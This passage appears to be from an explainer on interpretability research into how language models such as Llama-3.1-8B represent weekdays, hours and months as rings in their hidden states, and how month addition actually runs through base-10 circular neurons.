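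Gupta and colleagues tested both results in the same model. They first gave it sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. If the ring represented time continuously, each hour would turn the hidden state by about 2°. The hours turned it in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

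They then tested whether the model uses the small shift. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's hidden state up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the hidden state equally far off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model thus has a representation of the time of day that affects its answers, but that representation isn't the position between two weekdays.

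Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden states stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the uncertainty grew.

The smooth steering seems to depend on which layer is changed. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the hidden state at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains before the output. When Gupta and colleagues changed it at layer 2, the output barely moved near each weekday, then switched quickly to the next. They also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

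The spokes are weaker evidence than the hour tests. For changes along the ring, Llama is 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral 7B 6.7 times. But for changes in all directions combined, the ratio is only 1.12 in Llama and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model normally visits. They also point out that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

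Gupta and colleagues' test on web text also bears on the question Fu and colleagues left open. In 32,799 excerpts ending in a weekday, the hidden states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven distinct clusters appeared. The weekday classes are therefore well separated within any one context, although they look blurred in a plot of the raw hidden states.

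### Circles that the arithmetic bypasses

A model may represent a cyclic concept as a clear ring and still not use the ring to do cyclic addition. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B adds months, it reads the starting month from the ring but adds in ordinary base 10. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter most for month and weekday sums are among the same 28.

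These neurons do use circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A sum of 14, for example, has one position on the circle of period 10 and another on the circle of period 5, and together the positions identify the number. To check that the circles affect the model's answers, Feucht and colleagues located them using plain addition, then changed the positions in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved towards those for the new sum, although the change had to be ten times as large as the model's own signal.

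The separation between adding and converting also explains some of the model's mistakes. It often fails when the answer runs past December. For "twenty months after October", the right sum is 30, which corresponds to June. When the model got such questions wrong, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the tests and failed only to convert it to the right month.

Feucht and colleagues studied only forward sums. Models might still use the calendar ring to answer questions they didn't test, such as which month comes four months before July or how many months lie between July and September.
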